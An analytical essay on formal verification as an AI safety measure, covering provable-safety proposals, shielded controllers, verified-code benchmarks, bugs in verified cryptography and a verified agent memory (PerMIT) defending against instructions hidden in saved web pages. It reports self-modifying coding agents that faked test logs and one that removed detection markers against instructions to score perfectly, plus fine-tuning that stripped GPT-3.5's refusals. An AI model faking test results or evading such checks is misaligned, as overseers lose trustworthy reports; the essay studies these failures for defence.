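In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the requirement for a certificate into machines. A chip would be the recipient of proof-carrying code, running a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys the chip's specification. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat the safeguards on all of them.

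Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, while people keep control of the specifications. They expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Developers would use AI to turn what a network has learned into such code. Nobody has yet done this for a frontier language model, so this part of the proposal is a research goal.

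A chip of this kind fits the strong thesis in one respect, because it can't act without the proof file itself, even if a proof is known to exist. The proof can still be classical.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no safety proof exists, malicious AIs will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. This claim is too strong, because every sound formal system leaves some safe programs without a proof, and those programs have no vulnerability to exploit. The better argument for demanding a certificate is that without one, people can't tell a safe program from one whose flaw nobody has found yet.

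### When deciding and building are the same computation

For a model with finitely many states, a computer can determine whether a safe controller exists, and the same calculation produces one if it does. For example, a tank's level, in whole litres, might have to stay between 1 and 9. At each step, the controller turns a pump on, which adds 1 or 2 litres, or off, which lets 1 or 2 litres drain away. The exact amount is unpredictable.

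An action is safe at a given level if every possible result stays in range. Turning the pump on is safe at levels up to 7, because 7 + 2 = 9. Turning it off is safe from level 3, because 3 − 2 = 1. So the safe actions are:

- at levels 1 and 2, on
- at levels 3 to 7, on or off
- at levels 8 and 9, off

Every level has a safe action, and every safe action leads to another level on the list, so a controller that follows the list always keeps the level within the range. The list is a witness for "some safe controller exists", and anyone can check it with a few additions.

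Now suppose the level must stay between 1 and 3. At level 1, turning the pump on leads to 2 or 3, which are both in range. At level 3, turning it off leads to 2 or 1. But at level 2, turning it on could lead to 4 and turning it off could lead to 0, so the computer crosses out level 2. In the next round, it also crosses out levels 1 and 3, because the action that was safe at each could lead to level 2. No levels remain, so no safe controller exists.

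This is the procedure that checked whether the supervisor for two controllers could avoid a trap. The computer starts with the set W₀ of all permitted states and repeats

Wₖ₊₁ = {states in Wₖ with an action whose every result is in Wₖ}.

Each round either removes a state or changes nothing, so with finitely many states the process must stop. If the starting state is never removed, the remaining safe actions form a controller. If it is removed, the order in which states were removed gives a way to defeat every controller. In the small tank, the level leaves the range within two steps under any controller if the pump adds 1 litre when it is on at level 1, and the level changes by 2 litres at level 2 in whichever direction the controller chose.

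The calculation therefore always determines whether a safe controller exists, and provides a witness either way. But if the tanks share a water supply and have to be controlled together, listing every combined state soon becomes impossible as tanks are added, as it does for a large Hex board. Ten tanks with nine levels each have about 3.5 billion combined states, and 30 have about 4 × 10^28.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, engineers use the result of such a calculation as a shield. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Suppose a learner tries to run the tank's pump when electricity is cheap. At levels 3 to 7, the shield allows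 any action. At level 8, it replaces "on" with "off", even if electricity is free. The level never leaves the range, even if the learner is an uninterpretable network that has barely begun training, provided that the model of the pump is right.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is mainly about whether anyone can get the model right. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and will not provide strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world any time soon. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that certain bugs would not make its software fail but had no proof that it would land. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper, answered the critique in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

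Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without specifying the temperature. In the same way, the tank model only has to include every amount of water the pump could add, without predicting the actual amount.

Allowing for a wider range of behaviour leaves the controller fewer safe actions. If the tank's level can change by anything from 1 to 4 litres per step, a controller can still keep it safe by running the pump at levels up to 5 and turning it off above that. If the change can be as much as 5 litres, level 5 has no safe action, and the next round eliminates every other level, so no safe controller exists. A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that sound models can feasibly be used to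 prove something useful. The tank shows that this is feasible for some systems, but it is little evidence about cities or economies. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, with three extra springs standing in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the simulation has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a model can be useful without showing that it can be sound.

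Dickson also objects that a proof about the world would need detailed data on its initial state. Ammann has the better argument here, because a cautious controller can work with poor data. Suppose the tank's sensor may be wrong by up to 2 litres. If the controller turns the pump on at readings of 5 or less, the true level is at most 7, where "on" is safe. If it turns the pump off at readings of 6 or more, the true level is at least 4, where "off" is safe. The level stays in range even though nobody knows it exactly.

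As a further defence, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup if they differ. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because it can test the assumptions the guarantee depends on. The commenter thought monitoring was a good idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The monitor helps only if the first sign of trouble comes before the harm. If the pump unexpectedly adds 3 litres at level 4, the monitor can react while the level is still 7, but if this happens at level 7, the tank is already at 10.

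### How strong the guarantee has to be

Dickson says the programme's supporters promise failure rates of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñé replies that the framework requires a quantified bound on the probability of failure. Ammann distinguishes a proof that an event never happens, a proof that its probability is at most some number, and a proof that an estimate will become correct with enough computation.

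This corrects the description, but a bound also has to be low enough for the decision at hand. For a power grid, a 1% chance of overheating in a year may be acceptable if the damage is modest. For a DNA synthesiser, a 1% chance per attempt of making a forbidden sequence would be nearly useless, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding. The programme does need bounds close to zero against attackers who can try repeatedly.

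Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough, and describes the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to prove that for the next few steps the system will stay in states from which the cautious controller can recover, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. When that proof fails, the cautious controller takes over. The tank shield works on this principle, since checking one step ahead is enough once the computer has worked out which levels are recoverable. Somebody still has to prove that the cautious controller is safe indefinitely, but it is a much simpler program.

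Another worry is that a very capable AI could hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which limits it to one bit of influence. This works for a problem such as finding the shortest route when there are no ties, but it works poorly for software because many programs can meet the same specification. A developer could ask for the first suitable program in alphabetical order, which is unique, but the AI would then have to prove that every earlier program is unsuitable. As a fallback, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry.

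### Harms that nobody can specify

Dickson doubts that anyone will be able to specify the harms that matter most. His examples include DNA that could make people ill and chatbots that misinform. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body.

For viruses, Ammann proposes proving something narrower, namely that a virus can't infect people. This would involve checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether the pair could let the virus in. That requires simulating patches of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, so Ammann would allow the synthesis of risky fragments for which an antibody is available. Ammann concedes that the scheme is beyond current capabilities. It also covers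 only infection, so a toxin that damages cells from outside would need its own specification.

Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots. Natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and guaranteed safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. But Ammann also says that the programme is for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the same post asks how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. The commenter also asks what share of economically valuable work would be covered if the answer is to let such systems produce only formally checked solutions. Ammann gives no figure in the post, but argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

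The two also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at proving theorems, but says the bottleneck is writing the models and specifications, and that an AI able to remove it would arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a model and find counterexamples, while people audit the result. Part of the evidence is that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, but this measures theorem proving, where Dickson already accepts that AI is improving. WorldCoder, a system that writes models of its environment as code, is more relevant to his objection, but it is an early demonstration.

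Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a proof about a DNA synthesiser describes the actual machine being sold. The proof can be checked anywhere, but checking it would not reveal a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor in the machine. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the certificate to a particular system, and secure hardware to detect tampering. Buyers would then have to trust the hardware instead of the seller, and Ammann accepts that they would need grounds for doing so.

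Dickson is right about open-ended harms. The replies are strongest for engineered systems with few variables and a safe fallback, where demanding a certificate is already realistic.

### AI-written verified code

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. Under the plan, AI would help experts build world models and proofs, and a verified "gatekeeper" would stand between a powerful AI and the equipment it controls.

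Some supporters of formal methods have since narrowed their focus to software security. In late 2025, the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Its author still liked the framework paper but called it "very scifi", and saw more value in straightforward work that nobody was doing by default. The author also thought the word "guarantee" suggests a single perfect barrier, when formal methods should be one imperfect layer among several. Ammann had made a related argument in defence of the programme, saying that removing the bugs attackers exploit would be a large gain even if the programme never got beyond software.

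The approach suits software because software runs in an environment made largely of precise rules. Tegmark and Omohundro give "Nobody gains access without valid credentials" as one example of a property that is easy to specify. The obstacle has been the labour required, which AI could reduce.

The largest test reported in the newsletter is a 2025 benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write a program along with whatever the checker needs to verify it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

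| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Part of the difference comes from the tools. Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver and needs only hints from the programmer, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof. The tasks also differ between languages. Adding a description in ordinary English barely changed the results. On the related task of verifying Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, so the 2025 figures probably understate what models can do in late 2026.

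Even a 27% success rate is useful, because a sound checker rejects the failures. If attempts at a task succeeded independently 27% of the time, ten attempts would have about a 96% chance of producing a verified program. In practice, some tasks are much harder than others and repeated attempts fail on the same ones, so the gain from retrying is smaller.

Results were far worse when models also had to write the specification. In VerifyThisBench, another 2025 benchmark, models get only an English description and must write a specification, a program and a proof. o3-mini, one of the strongest models tested, passed less than 4% of the tasks. The tasks and models differ from those in the vericoding benchmark, so the missing specification may not explain the whole gap.

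A checker can't detect that a specification is too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The benchmark VeriEquivBench has 2,389 problems and a formal measure of how well a specification matches the code. That measure can expose the empty-list mistake, but a program and its specification can match exactly and still differ from what the user wanted.

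### Two kinds of Gödel machine

An AI that can write verified code could apply the same rule to its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system in 2003 and called it a Gödel machine. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The search works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its current code, what its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after finding a proof that making the change now leads to higher expected utility than carrying on as before.

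The alternative to making a change is to carry on, which includes searching for better changes. A valid proof therefore shows that the change is worth making even though the machine could wait for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is optimal in this sense, relative to the axioms and the utility measure.

The Gödel machine strictly follows the demand for explicit certificates. It rewrites itself only after finding a proof that a specific piece of new code is beneficial. A proof that exists but hasn't been found is not enough, nor is a theorem that some beneficial change exists. If the new code would also act on proofs it has yet to find, the machine may run into the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor.

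In practice, such proofs are rarely available. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a change to a large AI system will make it better at programming, because nobody has axioms that describe programming tasks and the behaviour of language models well enough. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with tests. Their coding agent edits its own code, while the language model it is built on stays fixed. The researchers' program then runs the new version on programming benchmarks. Working versions go into an archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

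The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. No Gödel machine that requires proofs of its changes has achieved anything comparable. Each new version is a witness that anyone can run, but the tests support only a claim about its success rate on similar tasks and don't show that a change preserves safety.

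The experiments also showed how a test can go wrong. Some agents faked logs of tests they had not run on their code. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to reduce this faking, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. A proof requirement would have blocked that change only if the specification had been about whether the tests were actually run, rather than what appeared in the log.

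## How verified properties relate to the behaviour of deployed systems

A formal guarantee, like a log of tests, can look right while the system behind it fails, because its proof concerns a model and people rely on a machine. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the theorem to be true of the running system, but that the proof doesn't check. Take the tank controller, which opens the inlet when the level is 8 litres or lower. Its theorem can fail to describe the real tank in at least seven ways:

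- Nobody ran the proof through a checker, and one of its cases is wrong.
- The checker has a bug and accepts a false proof.
- The controller is correct, but the program that reads the sensor passes on an old reading.
- The controller stores the level in three bits, which hold numbers only up to 7. A level of 9 turns into 1, and the inlet opens.
- The specification allows 10 litres, but the tank leaks above 9.
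- The inlet sometimes adds 3 litres per step, although the proof assumes at most 2.
- A technician later changes the threshold from 8 to 9.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. In his account, the word "program" can mean an algorithm, which is an abstract structure that mathematicians can prove theorems about, or something running on a machine, which has physical effects. Only experience with such machines can support claims about those effects. A proof can settle how a program behaves on an abstract machine because the proof's author stipulates how that machine works. On a real chip, the claim that an instruction adds two numbers is empirical and could be false.

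Ten computer scientists sent the journal an angry letter criticising the editors for publishing the article and accusing Fetzer of misunderstanding the field. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in 1989 that all applied mathematics has a gap between the model and the thing modelled. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold also proves something about a model, and people still find the calculation useful.

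Britain's Ministry of Defence promoted a microprocessor called Viper as formally proved. Avra Cohn, who did much of the verification, warned in 1989 that her proofs related one description of the chip to another and couldn't cover the device itself. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed Viper, sued the ministry over its claims about the proof, but went into liquidation before a court could hear the case.

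Fetzer was right that a proof alone can't guarantee a machine's behaviour. But his argument doesn't show how often the gap between proof and machine causes failures, and finding that out requires studying bugs in real systems.

### Where the bugs in verified software are

Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues published early evidence of how verified software behaves in practice in 2011. Their tool Csmith generates random C programs, and they compared how each program behaved when built with different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They also found bugs in CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, but only in the unverified parts. In about six years of processor time, they found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

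In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three in specifications and two in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. Both studies suggest that proofs remove bugs from the part they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the code, specifications and tools around it.

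Cryptographic libraries have a longer record in everyday use. HACL*, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to different platforms. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of its developers, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the team found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

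*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Bhargavan's employer, Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper). Nine were in unverified code. One, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in Signal's protection against quantum computers. Another was an integer overflow. The affected library numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter, which, unlike a mathematical integer, returns to 0 after 4,294,967,296 messages. The encryption is safe only if no number repeats, and with one common cipher, a repeat can let an attacker forge messages.

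In a post a week after Kobeissi's first findings, Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs, including one he had introduced himself in code that his test machines never ran. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and he listed what users must trust besides the proofs, including the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries.

### Proofs that nobody ran

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* responded to that post by identifying three errors inside the verified part. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company, and it gives one side of a bitter dispute in which it accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and rejecting its fixes before adopting them. The errors, however, are easy to check.

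The simplest concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. To expand a shortened number y again, a program should compute

(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

and round down. The term 2^(d−1) is half the divisor, so this amounts to rounding to the nearest whole number. The formal specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for the shortening step. With d = 4, the value 0 should expand to 0, but under the specification it becomes 104. The value 1 should become 208 and becomes 312. Symbolic Software claims that the specification is wrong for every input at all five sizes it discusses. At d = 11 that is an exaggeration, since the two formulas differ for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

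The running code used the correct formula, so it was impossible to prove that the code met the specification, and anyone who tried to complete the proof would have discovered the specification's mistake. The mistake remained because the build settings made the proof checker accept that module without checking it. The second error, a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption, remained for the same reason, and the running code was again correct.

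The third error was a false lemma, which stated that certain 12-bit values (0 to 4,095) each fit in a single bit. The project's documentation listed the file containing the lemma as fully verified, but a comment in the file described a weaker check, and the default build accepted the file's proofs without checking them because checking was slow. According to Symbolic Software, none of the project's automated runs ever turned on the full check.

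These errors were not directly useful to an attacker, so "vulnerability" is a strong word for them, but they show that a claim of verification can be wrong even within the part it covers. A fourth error, in the specification of multiplication for the signature standard ML-DSA, undermined proofs about the versions of the code written for faster processors.

Kobeissi's thirteen findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because he was looking for faults where verified and unverified code meet. His comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic library is more useful to a buyer because it gives them two things to ask about. Both projects had the same types of failure, but they differed in how well they documented what they had proved and in whether they reran the proofs automatically after each change.

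### Checkers and translators

Running a proof through a checker helps only if the checker works. Lean's core checker is small, but some proofs rely on Lean accepting the result of a compiled program without checking each step. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses this feature for a search too large to check otherwise. Its proof therefore also depends on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library working correctly. Lean also doesn't confirm that the compiled program matches the current definitions. The researchers used an outdated version of a toy program to get Lean to accept a proof of "false", from which every statement follows. As a precaution, they selected 744 of their calculations, about 1% of the total, and repeated 382 of them with a slower method that doesn't use the compiled library. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't accept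 proofs that rely on compiled programs in this way.

A dishonest developer could also attack the checker. Lean lets users write programs that manipulate its internals, and these can insert statements that bypass the core checker. The strict checker that Xin and colleagues describe doesn't defend against this because it has to be fast enough for millions of requests. They name slower, stricter tools, such as lean4checker and Comparator. A regulator should use one of these when a proof file comes from a company that profits from approval.

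Translation is another source of error. Engineers seldom prove theorems about a program's source text directly. They translate it into a proof assistant's language or write a model of it by hand. hax, the tool Cryspen uses for verification, translates Rust code in 35 phases. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five cryptographic programs written with deliberate flaws to show what an attacker or a careless programmer could do. All five compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning. In some of them, the translated model behaves differently from the Rust program, so a correct proof about the model would not apply to the program.

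Translating theorems can introduce the same kind of mistake. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one person, directing many AI agents in parallel, moved the CompCert proofs from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. If an agent mistranslates a statement, Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong statement, and other agents may build on it. People can catch such mistakes by comparing the definitions and final theorems in the two languages, which is much less work than reading the proofs.

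A theorem can be valuable even if it depends on a hand-written model. StarkWare's S-two system produces short certificates that a program ran correctly. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that when the equations behind such a certificate hold, there exists a run of the program that agrees with the public data. Readers must still trust that the Lean model matches StarkWare's code. While writing the proof, the researchers found that the design needed extra checks in one place, and StarkWare also strengthened a security bound that turned out to be too weak. The theorem's conclusion is an existence claim, and a user who accepts the certificate acts on that claim without seeing the run.

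### Signal's code, down to the machine instructions

The largest recent attempt to shrink the trusted base is AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri report that AI agents proved the main security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proof is about the compiled program, so a bug in the Rust compiler can't invalidate it. The proof doesn't rely on a translator from Rust either, though the agents did need a model of how the processor executes each instruction.

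People and AI models wrote Signal's security goals as formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Agents then produced the proofs in four weeks and flagged about 1% of the work for a person to recheck. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to show that the machine instructions implement it. The short summary attached to the announcement gives a total of over three million lines, less than half as many.

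One property the ten theorems establish is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a key today can't use it to read past messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means the conversation becomes private again some time after an intruder loses access to a device.

A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who would read six million lines, and estimated that a paperback holds roughly 10,000. At that length, the proof would fill 650 paperbacks. Lean checks the steps, so people have to read only the trusted part, which Libnanews puts at about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. That would fill between two and three paperbacks, which people could feasibly read, though it would take a long time.

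The researchers also tested their specification by putting two long-repaired bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents had given up. Still, two bugs are a small sample. If these were typical of the bugs that matter, and the specification missed a share m of such bugs, it would catch both with probability (1 − m)². That is still 5% when m is 78%, so the test alone can't rule out a specification that misses most such bugs, and confidence in the specification has to rest mainly on the experts' review.

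According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proof does not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, the use of multiple devices, or side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic components work as described, so it would not detect a byte-order error in one of them, like the one Kobeissi reports. The theorems concern version 0.105.4, compiled for one type of processor under Linux, so they don't automatically apply to the next release.

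Tom's Hardware quotes DeepMind's paper as concluding that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The team spent most of its effort on specifications. For Signal, it could start from cryptographers' definitions of secrecy.

### Rounding and certified neural networks

Neural-network verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. The common 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217, so a computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. An invented network can exploit this. Let one part of it compute

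d = 1 − ((16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216),

and let its output be

y = ReLU(x + 2d − 2)

for an input x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic d = 0, so y = ReLU(x − 2) = 0 for every input, and a verifier can correctly prove that y never exceeds 0.5. On a computer that works from left to right in 32-bit numbers, the inner sum rounds to 16,777,216, the bracket comes to 0 and d = 1. The output is then ReLU(x), which reaches 1.

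Rounding can invalidate certificates for ordinary networks too, although the effect is smaller. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this in 2020 with a verifier that is complete in exact arithmetic. They adjusted images until the verifier could only just certify them as robust. For some of these images, they found a slightly altered version within the certified range that the running network misclassified.

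Some verifiers account for the rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds always contain the exact result. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued in 2025 that this isn't enough, because the user needs bounds on what the deployed network computes. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the additions, and every verifier they tested approved a network that misbehaved once deployed. In the invented network, a verifier that uses 64-bit numbers, or subtracts 16,777,216 before adding 1, gets d = 0 exactly and detects no problem. Graphics processors add to the difficulty because the order in which they add numbers can change from one run to the next.

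One way to guard against rounding error is to add a margin to the certified bound. If a certificate shows that y stays below 0.4, and an analysis shows that rounding can change y by at most 0.05 in any order of operations, then y stays below 0.45 on the machine. The same analysis would reveal the problem with the invented network, because a single addition near 16,777,216 can be wrong by 1. Some networks, such as the earlier example y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), need no margin. The exact differences there are at most 1 and rounding to the nearest number can't push them above 1, so the certified bound y ≤ 1 also holds on the machine. For a deep network with millions of operations, worst-case error bounds can become too wide to support a useful guarantee.

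### A verified memory for AI agents

Nobody can verify a large language model in this way, but engineers can verify the software around it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's long-term memory. An attacker can hide an instruction on a web page, and an agent that saves the page may act on the instruction weeks later. PerMIT treats all outside content as untrusted unless the user typed or approved it.

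The system uses two language models. One can search the untrusted memory but has no tools. The other plans and acts, but receives each untrusted item only as a label, such as "item 17". If a saved page contains an e-mail address and the acting model tries to send a message to it, the software pauses and displays the exact address, its source and the user's original instruction. The software sends the message only if the user, or another model acting as verifier, approves.

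Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Action Integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same user inputs and the same random choices but may have completely different untrusted content. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the acting model behaves the same way in both:

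DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is the full record of displays and decisions and Beh is the sequence of the model's operations, tool calls and replies. Hidden content can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

Both theorems hold for every strategy the acting model might follow, so nobody has to analyse the model. The same was true of the learner behind the tank's shield.

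The theorems assume that the software labels each item by its true source, that stored items never change, and that the gate displays them faithfully. They don't require the decisions to be good, so a gate that approves everything would satisfy both theorems without protecting anyone. In an attack benchmark called Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when language models made the decisions, but that is a test result, not a proven guarantee.

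Approval also permits more than a user might expect, because it is tied to a particular value and tool, not to the purpose or the other values in the same call. Suppose the user approves a colleague's address for a lunch invitation, and later approves a passport number for an e-mail to a travel agent. Action Integrity then allows an e-mail that sends the passport number to the colleague.

Lean has checked PerMIT's theorems for the single-user case. PerMIT also lets users share memories that enough people have approved, but the guarantees for sharing rest on written proofs, further assumptions and simulations. The preprint lists its assumptions and the places where the Lean model differs from the system, and an outsider needs both lists to judge what must be trusted without proof. As libcrux shows, it matters that most readers can't run the proof, because the Lean files are available only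 on request.

### The environment and later changes

A proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading some rows of common memory chips can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. A proof that a program never alters a certain value doesn't rule out the chip altering it. Fetzer's argument implies that such failures can occur, and engineers discovered this one by experiment.

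People are part of the environment too. Another commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that strong encryption gives little protection if the phone at either end is insecure. Even though all ten theorems remain true, an intruder who controls the phone can read a message on the screen before libsignal encrypts it.

Even if every assumption holds at deployment, someone may later change the system. In the two-unit network above, if retraining raises the first unit's output weight from 1 to 1.1, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1.1, which violates the bound y ≤ 1. The certificate is still valid for the old weights, but the deployed network no longer uses them. Small changes can matter for language models as well. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with many harmful requests. Nobody had proved that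 model safe, but any guarantee tied to its original weights would not have applied to the fine-tuned version.

For ordinary software, Bhargavan says the standard remedy is to rerun the proofs automatically before accepting any change. Rerunning them for a large network might take too long. The alternative is a theorem that doesn't depend on the part that changes. Because PerMIT's theorems cover every strategy of the acting model, developers can fine-tune or replace that model without a new proof. If they replace a model that makes decisions at the gate, they have to test the new one.

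### Adding up the gaps

A regulator can combine these gaps with the union bound. For any events A₁ to Aₖ, the chance that at least one of them happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A₁ or … or Aₖ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ).

This holds whether or not the events are independent. The table applies it to a controller over one year. All the numbers are invented.

| How the controller could turn out unsafe | Tests only | Ordinary proof | Perfect proof |
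|---|---|---|---|
| Its code violates the specification | 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Code around it is wrong | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Machine arithmetic changes a result | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The specification misses a harm | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| The environment breaks an assumption | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| A later change invalidates the proof or the tests | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Upper bound on the total | 18% | 8.5% | 8% |

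The 0.5% for an ordinary proof allows for unchecked modules and faulty tools. A perfect proof has neither, but it removes only that term.

Suppose the regulator approves a controller only if the upper bound is below 10%. An ordinary proof is then what gets the controller approved, and a perfect proof isn't needed. If the limit is 5%, even a perfect proof won't get it approved. The regulator could instead ask the developer to have outsiders review the specification, test the surrounding code harder and install a monitor. If these measures reduce the specification term to 1%, the surrounding-code term to 1% and the environment term to 0.5%, the bound for an ordinary proof falls to 4.5%, which is under the limit.

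The bound is conservative. With an ordinary proof, the chance of at least one of the six failures would be 8.2% if they were independent, and could be as low as 3% if they tended to occur together. The serious weakness is that the sum covers only the failures someone thought to list. Before 2014, few such tables would have included Rowhammer. The figures are also hard to estimate. Bug histories like that of HACL* help with estimates for the surrounding code, but nobody has comparable records for specifications of what an AI system should do.

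### What an explicit construction adds

Constructive logic wouldn't have closed any of these gaps, because the false lemma in libcrux, the repeating counter and the missing rounding analysis are unrelated to the law of excluded middle. A constructive proof also passes through the same checkers and translators as a classical one.

An existence theorem without a witness has a smaller trusted base only because it claims less. A proof that some safe controller exists for the tank can still contain an error, pass a faulty checker, use a bad specification or rest on a wrong assumption about the inlet. Problems with surrounding code, rounding and later changes arise only once someone builds a controller. People can test some of the theorem's assumptions before then, for example by measuring how much water the inlet adds.

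An explicit controller makes more checks possible. An inspector can compare a fingerprint of the certified file with one of the file on the machine, which reveals any later change. Engineers can put old bugs into a copy to see whether the specification catches them, as DeepMind's researchers did with Signal's code. They can also run the controller on the actual chip to compare its outputs with the model's predictions, and monitor it once it is in use.

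These are strong reasons to want a particular system rather than just a theorem that one exists. But all these checks work equally well when the proof about that system is classical.
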